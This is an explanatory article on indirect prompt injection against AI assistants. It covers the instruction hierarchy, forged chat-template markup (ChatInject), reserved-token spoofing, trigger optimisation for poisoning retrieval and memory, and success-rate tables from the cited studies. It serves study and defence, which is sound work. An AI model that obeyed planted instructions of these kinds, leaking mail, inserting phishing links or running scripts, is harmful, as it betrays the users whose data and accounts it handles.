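# Instruction-injection attacks on language model assistants and the role of similarity

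## What is an instruction-injection attack, and what can it imitate?

Instruction injection is an attack on AI assistants that read material their users did not write. The attacker puts an instruction into a web page, an email, a document or the output of a tool, and an assistant that later reads it carries it out instead of, or in addition to, what the user asked. Security researchers mostly call this indirect prompt injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is widely considered the foremost security threat to AI agents, meaning assistants that act through tools as well as answer in text. An injected instruction could cause an agent to leak its user's email or pay the wrong person.

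### One sequence of tokens

The attack is possible because a language model receives all its text through a single input. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, and extends the sequence one token at a time. That sequence includes the application developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and whatever the tools return.

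Role tags mark where each part begins and who supplied it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a published format called harmony. Each message consists of a reserved token, the name of a role, a second reserved token, the content and a closing token. The roles are system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool; what most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message. Other companies use different formats. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps four common request protocols onto three levels of privilege, with tools lowest, users above them and system-type instructions highest. One of the four, Anthropic's, puts tool results inside user messages as labelled blocks, but they still belong at the tool level.

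A role tag is just a few more tokens in the sequence, and a model gives it only as much weight as it was trained to. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of that time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, which has access to everything.

### Which text may give orders

Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any in third-party content. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned, meaning that it fits the higher-ranked ones. It should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. The researchers were stricter about text from browsing or tools, and trained the model as if every instruction in it were misaligned.

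OpenAI (2025) took a similar position in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The spec lists tool outputs and quoted text under the heading "No Authority". This is a stronger rule than ranking them lowest, because a ranking only settles conflicts, and a planted instruction may not conflict with anything. For example, if the user asks for a summary and a planted line asks for a copy of the documents to be sent elsewhere, an assistant can do both. Under the "No Authority" rule, the assistant should still not treat the planted line as an instruction unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it.

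These documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the specification a target and says that production models do not yet fully match it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5-Mini respected the hierarchy 84.1% of the time, averaged over 16 benchmarks, and 94.1% after extra training to respect it.

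The hierarchy also helps to distinguish instruction injection from related attacks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as an attempt to override the system's instructions with a user's, and an injection as an attempt to override the user's instructions through a tool response. The user carries out a jailbreak but is the victim of an injection, and may never see the injected text. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks on a model's training data, which include poisoning, from attacks on the data it receives in use. Instruction injection is of the second kind and leaves the model itself unchanged.

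### An email thread with one planted request

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to summarise a thread of six emails about an office move. In five of them, a removal firm agrees to a date and a price of 12,000 dollars. The sixth, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the whole thread to an outside address. The manager's request appears under a user tag. When the assistant calls its mail-reading tool, all six emails come back under one tool tag, so the stranger's instruction has the same official standing as the firm's quotation. An assistant that respects the hierarchy writes the summary and perhaps mentions the forwarding instruction in the last email. The attack succeeds if the assistant forwards the thread.

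Whether a planted line is an attack depends partly on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues describe a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A defence therefore needs to consider the user's request as well as the suspicious sentence.

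Resemblance matters for the same reason. Feature similarity is the degree to which planted text shares properties with a genuine instruction, and an attacker who writes the sixth email can choose which of several properties to imitate.

Style is the easiest feature to copy. People tend to write to an assistant in short, direct requests without a greeting or signature, and they write differently to colleagues. A planted line in the style people use with assistants sounds like the manager, even though it appears under a tool tag. Researchers call it role confusion when a model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like.

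An attacker creates format similarity by imitating markup. The injected text can include characters that look like the end of a tool message and the start of a user turn, so that the next line seems to be tagged as the user's. The software that assembles the input can avoid converting these characters into the real reserved tokens. The model then receives the imitation as ordinary text, and how well it still works depends on the model's training.

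An injected instruction can be similar in topic to the user's request, even if its wording is stiff and it has no markup. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a thread about an office move. A planted request to leave the removal firm's cancellation fee out of the summary is closely related to that task, while a planted request to forward the thread has little to do with it.

Similarity of result means that the attack's output resembles the output the user asked for. If the planted line is an instruction to give the price as 2,000 dollars, the manager receives a summary of the right length on the right subject with one false number. This is called a near-target attack. It leaves no odd action for the manager to notice, whereas an attack that forwards the thread leaves a message in the sent folder.

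An injection can have some of these properties without the others. An attacker may use flawless user markup to request a poem, or place a formal sentence in the body of an email to request the altered price. Topic and result overlap most, since a false figure in the summary has to concern the thread.

### Nine dimensions of an attack

Similarity is only one of the ways attacks differ. Chang and colleagues classify attacks along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They consider the planted instruction together with the user's task and the system the instruction enters. They include a dimension only if it captures something the others miss and if changing the category changes what a defence must observe, where it must intervene or what it must assume. The last column of the table below relates their scheme to the kinds of similarity in the email example.

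| Dimension | Categories | What an annotator must know | Bearing on similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | The system's trust policy | None |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | The planted text | None |
| Presentation visibility | Visible or hidden | The planted text and what the user's view shows | None |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable, or in need of decoding or translation | The planted text and the reader's background | Slight: encoded text does not read like a request |
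| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | The planted text | Indirect: a condition can tie the attack to the user's topic |
| Agent state modification | No lasting change, or a change to memory or settings | The planted text and what the agent retains | None |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | The planted text and the user's task | Topic |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions occur, or only their content | The planted text, the user's task and the available actions | Result |
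| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the task | The planted text and the user's task | Result, in part |

Topic relation, intended effect and original-task completion are the dimensions that bear directly on similarity, and the ones that nobody can label without knowing what the user asked for. There is no dimension for style or markup. Chang and colleagues instruct their automatic annotator to separate the attacker's main objective from supporting deception such as cover stories. That suits a scheme about what attacks aim to do, but it leaves out the disguise, which is where an attack can be similar in style and format. They do not claim that the scheme is exhaustive.

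Original-task completion fits similarity of result only loosely, because it depends on whether the task is done correctly, not whether it looks done. The summary with the false price would count as task-disrupting, even if it seems normal to the manager. An attack that gets the assistant to send a finished report to both the right supervisor and a stranger would count as task-preserving.

The dimensions vary independently in attacks on real systems. Chang and colleagues describe one in which an attacker posted an issue in a public GitHub repository that looked like an ordinary problem report. When a user asked an agent to deal with the issue, the planted text led it to fetch information from private repositories and publish it in the public one. They label this attack on-topic and task-preserving because the theft happened within the workflow the user had authorised. In another attack, a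 document about Albert Einstein contained instructions that let Microsoft's Copilot finish the summary the user wanted, then made it store a malicious rule in its memory after the user answered a feedback question. This attack also preserved the task, but it was off-topic.

No fixed line separates on-topic from off-topic requests. Chang and colleagues treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, though both are travel, and suggest that operators draw the line to suit their own application. One study's figure for on-topic attacks may therefore include requests that would count as off-topic in another.

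### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the model follows the planted instruction. These two rates can differ widely. For example, if each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who gets ten tries at every test case succeeds in about 65% of cases, while the rate per attempt stays at 10%. Researchers often report separately how many of the users' own tasks the assistant completed, because an assistant can complete the task and follow the planted instruction in the same run.

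Chang and colleagues used the measure on 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool-using tasks. They had a model rewrite each attack so that it became on-topic, changed only content and depended on a condition. Against GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence, none of the original attacks succeeded, but 7 of the 40 rewritten ones (17.5%) did. This doesn't show that similarity caused the whole difference, because the rewriting changed three properties at once and one of them, conditionality, is not a form of resemblance. Chang and colleagues also chose this model partly because it resisted every original attack, so the attack success rate could not fall.

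An older experiment has a related weakness. In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave eight models a question along with search results, and planted in the results a second question that the same passage could answer. They measured the proportional fall in accuracy on the user's question, (Acc − Adv)/Acc, where Acc is accuracy without the planted text and Adv is accuracy with it. For most of the models, accuracy fell less when the planted text was an unrelated task, such as writing a haiku, than when it was a related question. But a haiku request differs from the user's question in both topic and form, while the related text was a factual question like the user's, so either difference could explain the result equally well.

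### Looking inside the model

Success rates record what a model did and leave open which property of the text led to it. Much of the work on explanations therefore examines the model's internal computation, beginning with attention. An attention head is a component that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Its formula is

weight = softmax(q·k/√d)

Here the query q is a list of numbers that the head computes from the current token, and the key k is a list of the same length that it computes from an earlier token. The product q·k multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the query and key match. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the lists, keeps the scores from growing just because the lists are long. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total,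 which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The head then uses the weights to mix another set of vectors, the values, one for each token.

Suppose a head has d = 64 and attends to three earlier tokens, one from the manager's request, one from the planted line and one from small talk in the thread. If q·k is 16, 8 and 0, dividing by √d = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the attacker rewords the planted line so that its product is also 16, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The manager's request loses almost a third of its weight, even though its wording hasn't changed, because the weights must sum to 1. Researchers call this kind of shift, in certain heads during an attack, the distraction effect. Queries and keys match in whatever respect the head learned in training, so two sentences that look alike to a human reader may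 score quite differently.

Each layer of a language model produces hidden activations, a long list of numbers for each token that encodes what the model has computed about that token so far. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates a property of the token from this list. It multiplies each activation by a fitted coefficient, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers can train a probe on text whose role is known, then apply it to the planted line in the sixth email to measure each token's userness, the probability the probe assigns to that token being user text. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the information affects what the model does, researchers need a further experiment, usually one in which they change the activations and observe the output.

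Probes and other detectors give each input a score, and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the common measure of how well those scores separate attacks from harmless inputs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless emails score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold an operator chooses or on how rare attacks are, so if one email in a million is hostile, most of the alarms from a detector with an excellent AUROC can still be false.

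## How is planted text made to look like a message from the user?

An attacker can plant a command by itself in an email, but most of the attacks that researchers test surround the command with text that imitates, to varying degrees, the setting of a real request. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of injection attacks, uses the term "structural spoofing" for text that imitates role labels, separator lines or chat markup. Such text works because the model may treat it as having the authority of the part of the conversation it resembles.

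### Commands and fake endings

In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) wrote the attacks of the time as formulas. In these, x is the material the user wants processed, p is the planted instruction with any data it needs, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. An attacker can also add c, a special character such as a line break; i, a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions; or r, a fake reply to the user's request. The table's last column gives each attack's average score against GPT-4.

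| Attack | Structure | Cue it copies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare command | x ⊕ p | The imperative form of a request | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | x ⊕ c ⊕ p | The break before a new message | 0.66 |
| Ignore | x ⊕ i ⊕ p | A user's change of mind | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | x ⊕ r ⊕ p | The reply that comes before the next request | 0.70 |
| Combined | x ⊕ c ⊕ r ⊕ c ⊕ i ⊕ p | All of the above | Highest of the five |

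A bare command resembles a real request only in its grammar. The ignore attack imitates a user who changes their mind halfway through a conversation, when a helpful assistant would follow the newer instruction. Fake completion puts a made-up assistant reply before the planted instruction. In an ordinary chat, the text after an assistant's reply is the user's next message, so a model that processes what looks like a finished summary of the removal firm's emails may treat the text after it as a new request. An attacker who can guess the user's task can write a suitable reply. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not guess it, so they used a generic line saying that the task was complete.

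Their score is the model's performance on the planted task, averaged over 49 pairings of seven tasks such as spam detection and summarisation. The bare command scored 0.62, and no single addition raised that by more than 0.08. GPT-4 mostly did what the planted text asked even without any disguise. The planted text also needed less disguise than it would in a modern agent, because Liu and colleagues put the user's task in the system message and the untrusted data in the user message, so the planted text already had a user tag. Their results therefore don't show whether a fake reply helps a tool result pass for a user message.

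Later versions imitate the application more closely. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) treats a fake completion as relatively weak when the attacker must guess the headings that the application puts before instructions and replies, but much harder to defend against when the attacker knows them. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a multi-turn version in which the attacker adds one or more invented requests and replies before the malicious instruction.

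### A message that claims to come from the user

An attacker can also just state that the text is from the user. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, includes such an attack. The attacker writes the planted text as an important message from the user to the model, gives both their names, and asks the model to do another task first. The text copies no markup and appears under a tool tag like everything around it. The claim might still influence a model that has learned to obey users and can't verify who wrote the text.

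This phrasing clearly outperformed three others, including an ignore attack and a bare to-do item. The four also differ in urgency and length, so the ranking does not show that the claimed sender made the difference. Changing only the names is a cleaner test. Knowing the names of the user and the model raised the success rate by 1.9%, while wrong guesses weakened the attack significantly. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the test with a baseline that named nobody. The attack succeeded 12.69% of the time at baseline, 15.8% with the user's correct name and 11.1% with a wrong one. These percentages fit a test of 63 cases. If that was its size, the correct name produced two more successful attacks than the baseline, and the wrong name produced one fewer.

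Newer models no longer seem to follow planted instructions that use this wording. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted the attack in all 20 pairs of user task and planted task, with no added defence. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the attack failed against every model on 10 tasks with four attempts each, although the same models acted on other instructions planted in the same places. The wording has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against it, and its failure is weak evidence about whether a less familiar imitation of the user would work.

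### ChatInject

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) describes an attack that copies the target model's chat template, the fixed pattern of role tags and boundary markers that the model's software wraps around each message. The attacker places the forged markup inside a tool result. The forged text closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn with an attention-grabbing line, then a user turn with the planted instruction, and finally an assistant turn, as if it were time for the model to reply. If the forgery works, the model gives the instruction the user's rank in the hierarchy instead of the tool result's, which is the lowest.

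People who try to jailbreak a model can gradually weaken its refusals over several messages, but an attacker who plants text in an email gets only one attempt. To get around this limit, Chang, Jun and Lee created a multi-turn version of the attack that plants a whole conversation. They had GPT-4.1 write seven alternating turns in which an invented user explains why the attacker's task is needed and breaks it into harmless-looking steps, and an invented assistant agrees to carry it out. A forged system message describes the task as an additional request from the user.

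This gives four variants: a single command or a dialogue, each in plain text or in forged markup. The plain command is an ignore attack. The plain dialogue labels its speakers in ordinary words. Chang, Jun and Lee tested the variants on six open-weight models, using 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and 389 from AgentDojo. An attack succeeds on InjecAgent if the agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result, and on AgentDojo only if the agent completes every step of the planted task. The attacker did not know what the user had asked. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent, first for plain text and then for forged markup.

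| Model | InjecAgent, command | InjecAgent, dialogue | AgentDojo, command | AgentDojo, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 → 39.4 | 10.7 → 65.9 | 17.5 → 54.8 | 60.9 → 80.5 |
| gpt-oss | 0.0 → 14.2 | 0.1 → 16.9 | 0.3 → 51.4 | 3.6 → 55.5 |
| Llama 4 | 50.1 → 79.4 | 16.6 → 88.3 | 1.0 → 17.2 | 1.8 → 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 → 57.3 | 0.1 → 71.5 | 0.3 → 20.3 | 17.5 → 48.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7 → 67.4 | 17.2 → 61.0 | 5.9 → 29.3 | 12.3 → 13.9 |
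| Grok-2 | 16.5 → 17.7 | 1.6 → 10.4 | 6.1 → 19.3 | 23.7 → 24.7 |
| Average | 15.1 → 45.9 | 7.7 → 52.3 | 5.2 → 32.1 | 20.0 → 39.0 |

Forged markup raised the rate in all 24 comparisons, though some of the increases are too small to be meaningful. The rate rose least for Grok-2 in all four columns. Chang, Jun and Lee attribute this to its template, which separates roles only lightly and so gives an attacker less to forge.

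The dialogue had a less consistent effect. In plain text, it weakened the attack on InjecAgent, mostly because of Llama 4, but made it much stronger on AgentDojo. The plain dialogue worked on Qwen-3 in 60.9% of AgentDojo cases, more often than the forged command did, so a convincing story was at least as effective in that setting as convincing markup. The number of turns hardly affected the success rate.

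The attacks usually also made models less likely to complete the user's own task. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attack, 50.9% with a plain command in the tool result and 28.3% with a forged one. On most models that had markers for reasoning or tool calls, adding a forged piece of either to the end of the single command raised the attack success rate further. On GLM-4.5, the forged tool call raised the rate from 20.3% to 36.0% on AgentDojo. On gpt-oss, both additions lowered it slightly.

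### Borrowed, mixed and damaged templates

An attacker often doesn't know which model will read the email. Chang, Jun and Lee tried each model's template on the others. They measured how similar two templates were by running their role tags through a model and comparing the resulting activations, using smaller relatives for three of the target models. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the borrowed template was more similar to the target's own. On AgentDojo, Qwen-3 followed 54.8% of the commands in its own template, 47.0% in Kimi K2's (the most similar) and 19.2% in Grok-2's (the least similar). It followed 17.5% of plain commands, which had no template.

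A poor imitation of a user message could be less effective than no imitation. On InjecAgent, Llama 4 followed half of the plain commands, but only 14.0% of those in GLM-4.5's chat template and 22.2% of those in Qwen-3's.

The developers of closed models do not publish their templates, so the attacker had to use templates from other models. The gpt-oss template raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Chang, Jun and Lee infer that companies use similar markup across their own models. However, a template from the same company was not always the most effective. On InjecAgent, Grok-3 was most vulnerable to the template of Google's Gemma 3, with a success rate of 50.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted most borrowed templates on AgentDojo, and even Gemma's raised the rate only from 8.2% to 10.3%.

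Mixing templates gives the attacker less need to guess which one the target uses. Wherever the forged message needs a role tag, the attacker strings together the corresponding tags from all six open models, so that the target's own is among them. Against the three models tested, this worked better than the plain command and gave more consistent results than a randomly chosen template, which works well only when it happens to match. The mixture worked best when the most similar template came first, and the number of templates in it made little difference.

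Chang, Jun and Lee also tested damaged templates, since a defender could write a filter that deletes known markup. They randomly removed, replaced or inserted characters, affecting 10% of the template. On all three models they tried, the damaged forgeries still succeeded more often than the corresponding plain attacks. But when they rewrote the templates in Unicode characters that look almost the same to a person but produce different tokens, the success rate on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen-3, from 51.4% to 0.3% for gpt-oss and from 17.2% to 1.5% for Llama 4. The lower rates are about the same as those for plain commands.

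They tried three defences that change the prompt on Qwen-3 and Grok-3: warning the model about embedded instructions and fake roles, putting delimiters around tool results, and repeating the user's request afterwards. Forged commands and dialogues still succeeded more often than plain attacks did with no defence. The defences may still have had some effect, because the plain attacks were weaker to begin with. Two separate detectors lowered the success rate for every variant, but they also deleted the whole of any tool result they flagged, which left the agent unable to do the user's task. The detectors missed plain dialogues more often than forged ones, probably because they were reacting to the markup.

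### Is it resemblance that works?

Forged markup makes the planted text longer, breaks it into turns and puts part of it in a system message, and any of these changes might make a model more likely to obey. The single-command version of ChatInject keeps the words of the plain attack, so a more persuasive request cannot explain its gain. The dialogue version also adds a story and an assistant that has already agreed, so its gain over a plain command could come from that added content.

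Templates borrowed from other models help control for length and structure, because they also add markers and divide the text into turns. On AgentDojo, GLM-4.5 obeyed 20.3% of the forged commands when they were in its own template and at most 3.3% when they were in another model's. For GLM-4.5, the markup clearly has to match the model's own template.

A matching template can help the attacker because its text resembles real markup, and also because the software that prepares the input may convert that text into the model's actual reserved tokens. If that happens, the model receives real markers rather than an imitation. Chang, Jun and Lee ran their models through an online service, where conversion depends on the server's software. Randomly damaging a tenth of the characters doesn't rule out conversion, since a twelve-character marker has about a 28% chance of surviving intact (0.9¹²).

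Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, separated the two advantages on models they ran themselves. They planted the same characters every time and changed only how the software turned the forged markers into tokens. In one condition each marker became a single reserved token, and in another it became several ordinary ones. Since the second condition also makes the input longer, they compared it with a third, which kept the reserved tokens and split up ordinary words elsewhere until the token counts were equal. They call the difference between these last two the identity gap:

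Δ = ASR(reserved tokens, matched length) − ASR(ordinary tokens)

The results below are percentages for InjecAgent cases in which the planted instruction calls a harmful tool. The last column is for the same injection with role labels in plain words.

| Model | Reserved tokens, matched length | Ordinary tokens | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
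| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 |

On the first three models, the reserved tokens accounted for most of the attack's success. On two of them, markup that imitated the markers in ordinary tokens did worse than plain words. This kind of attack is closer to a failure to clean the input than to the model mistaking who wrote the text. Qwen3-8B was an exception, because the text of the markers was nearly enough on its own, and capitalising their first letter lowered the attack's success rate by 39 percentage points. Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this reasoning, success with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly. Without the reserved tokens, the model apparently had to infer from the text that a new turn had begun.

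Text can also resemble a reserved marker inside the model, even if a person reading the email might see no resemblance. A model represents each token it reads as a vector, a list of numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhan and colleagues replaced the vector of each reserved marker with that of the nearest ordinary token, and the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time. They then had an attacker search for such substitutes against a system that never lets forged markers become reserved tokens. On the four models, the best spelling's success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack's. For three of them, that spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that had a similar vector.

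Zhan and colleagues, who tested only open-weight models, also found a gap on complete AgentDojo tasks, of 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested newer and mostly closed models. They combined forged markers, which the model receives as ordinary text, with content written like a user's message. Because a model may refuse a harmful task no matter who asks, they also measured how often it complied when the real user made the request. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% of the requests from the user and 47.8% of the same requests in a tool result. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% and 29.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 34.8% and 22.0%. So the models that ignore a plain claim to be the user can still obey a better imitation almost as often as they obey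 the user. The test favored the attacker because it allowed any characters in the tool result, while many real tools would filter or alter some of them.

That comparison tests the whole disguise. To test the content and the forged markers separately, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so that a user's words could appear inside a tool message with no forged markers nearby. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no hint of who is speaking, and added forged markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by the content but failed on the markers. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by the content. These results are more mixed than the account in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), which argues that style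 overwhelms role tags in a model's internal representation of who is speaking.

Models also seem to learn the two cues separately. Qwen3.5-27B initially failed both versions of the test completely. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist forged markers. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. However, the copy trained on markers was no better than before at resisting misleading content, and the copy trained on content was still fooled by forgeries of Qwen's own template.

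## How does similarity to the user's question bring planted text into the context?

In the example of the office move, the assistant read all six emails in the thread, so the stranger's instruction was certain to reach the model. A whole mailbox is usually too long for a model's input. When a user asks about a large collection, software searches it first and passes only a few items to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The collection might be a company's documents, part of the web or the assistant's own long-term memory. If the search doesn't select a planted instruction, the model never reads it, however well the text imitates a user.

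### How the search ranks passages

Many of these systems use an embedding model, a neural network that converts a piece of text into a list of numbers (its embedding). Texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for each document in advance and another for the question when it arrives, then usually compares them by cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

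Here u·v is a dot product, like q·k in the attention formula, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by both lengths leaves a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the vectors' directions. The software sorts the documents by this number and gives the model the K highest, a step called top-K selection.

The embeddings in this example have two entries, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. Suppose the manager asks what the removal firm will charge, and the question's embedding is (4, 3), with length 5. The firm's quotation has the embedding (5, 12), with length 13, so its similarity to the question is (20 + 36)/(5 × 13) = 0.86. A bare instruction to forward some emails has the embedding (−3, 4) and a similarity of 0. The attacker then adds a few words about removal costs to the start of the instruction, which changes the embedding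 of the whole message to (12, 5). Its similarity is now (48 + 15)/(5 × 13) = 0.97. If K is 1, the planted email enters the model's context instead of the quotation.

### Being selected and being obeyed

The attacker needs the planted text to be retrieved and then to change the model's answer, and these goals can conflict. A copy of the user's question would rank very high but would contain no instruction for the model. A forceful command may rank low because it has little to do with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the two goals the retrieval condition and the generation condition. It builds each planted text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where I is meant to change the model's answer and S makes the whole passage similar to the question.

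PoisonedRAG planted false information to produce wrong answers, so it was not strictly an instruction-injection attack. The attacker chose the questions in advance and planted five texts for each one. Adding these to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, even though the attacker had no access to the search model. A later attack, CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses only one planted text per question.

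In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the user's question. The attacker wanted a coding assistant that looks up documentation to recommend a malicious software package. They collected real programming questions, used 80% of them to prepare the attack and tested it on the rest. Each poisoned document contained a ranking sequence of up to 20 tokens, which raised its similarity to the first group of questions, and an inducing sequence, which was a code comment recommending the package.

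The attack succeeded in up to 67% of tests on GPT-4o and 51% on DeepSeek-R1. For one popular plotting library, it began to work once the attacker had poisoned about 3% of the documents on that library, or 0.01% of the whole database. When Ye and colleagues kept the ranking sequence but replaced the recommendation with text from a jailbreaking method, the poisoned documents still appeared in the search results about as often, but the assistant recommended the package much less often. However, adding the recommendation could lower a document's similarity score, so the researchers had to adjust the ranking sequence again.

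### One planted document among millions

Many tests of instruction injection skip the search by putting the planted text straight into the context, or by having the user ask for the latest email when that email is the attack. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search would retrieve a planted instruction. They used 11 public collections ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, took 100 ordinary questions for each, and planted one document per question. Documents containing only the instruction never reached the top five results.

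They then added a short "trigger fragment" to the start of the instruction. To find one, a program tries thousands of random token sequences, keeps those that bring the document closest to the question, and samples more like them. The attacker needs to know the question and be able to send text to the embedding model, but doesn't need to see the collection. With OpenAI's embedding model, a trigger cost about $0.21. On seven of the collections, triggers of five to ten tokens put the planted document in the top five almost every time. On two harder collections, triggers of about 15 tokens typically did so for more than 80% of questions.

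Chang, Bao and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often when the genuine documents in the collection matched the question poorly. The size of the collection made no visible difference. They measured the match by the similarity of the fifth-best genuine document to the question. This averaged about 0.64 on a small medical collection where the attack never failed. On the largest collection, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. At these averages, a planted document with a similarity of 0.78 would make the top five on the medical collection, but not for the questions where the attack failed.

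The optimised triggers resemble a user's question in how a particular embedding model represents them, and they need not form a sentence or sound like a user. For most of the embedding models tested, the document still ranked in the top five for more than 80% of questions when the trigger's tokens were scattered through it. For OpenAI's model, the figure fell to 6%. Triggers also didn't always transfer between models. One made for a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's, so an attacker needs a good guess about which model the target uses. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested only search by embeddings. They acknowledge that combining it with other search methods, or using a second model to reorder the results, could weaken the attack.

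The researchers also ran the whole attack on email assistants, using real messages from the Enron corpus and ten questions about common subjects in one user's mail. The assistants often reworded the question before searching. Even so, an email with an optimised trigger nearly always reached the top five search results, whereas one that repeated the user's question did so only 56% of the time in one task. The table shows results for GPT-4o when the planted email contained both the trigger and the user's question.

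| What the planted instruction asked for | Email in top five | GPT-4o did it |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 100% | 16% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 100% | 84% |
| Copy the instruction into an outgoing email | 100% | 18% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 98% |
| Run a harmful script, with one agent | 100% | 2% |
| Run a harmful script, with several agents | 100% | 80% |

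The search returned the planted email almost every time, but the attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 98% depending on what the email asked for and how the developers had built the system. Chang, Bao and colleagues suggest that the script ran more often in systems with several agents because the agent that executed it received it from a trusted agent and never saw the email. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow planted instructions less often. Newer models wouldn't change the search results much, since the embedding model ranks documents before the assistant's model reads them.

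Repeating the user's question in the email may also have made the model more likely to follow the planted instruction. In the phishing-link test, the email reached the top five every time with the trigger alone, but GPT-4o included the link in 66% of runs, compared with 84% when the email also repeated the question. The repeated question might have made the instruction seem more relevant, or moved the email higher within the top five. The results varied enough between repetitions of the test that the difference could also be due to chance.

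In *PIDP-Attack* (2026), the attacker can also add text to the user's query, which moves the query closer to the planted passages. This requires access to the user's input, which someone who only sends an email does not have.

### Planting a memory

An assistant with long-term memory stores records of past work and searches them in much the same way. An attacker may be able to add to those records just by using the assistant. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, MINJA, for agents whose users share one memory. Each record contains a past query and the agent's reasoning about it. For each new query, the agent retrieves the three to five records with the most similar queries and uses them as examples.

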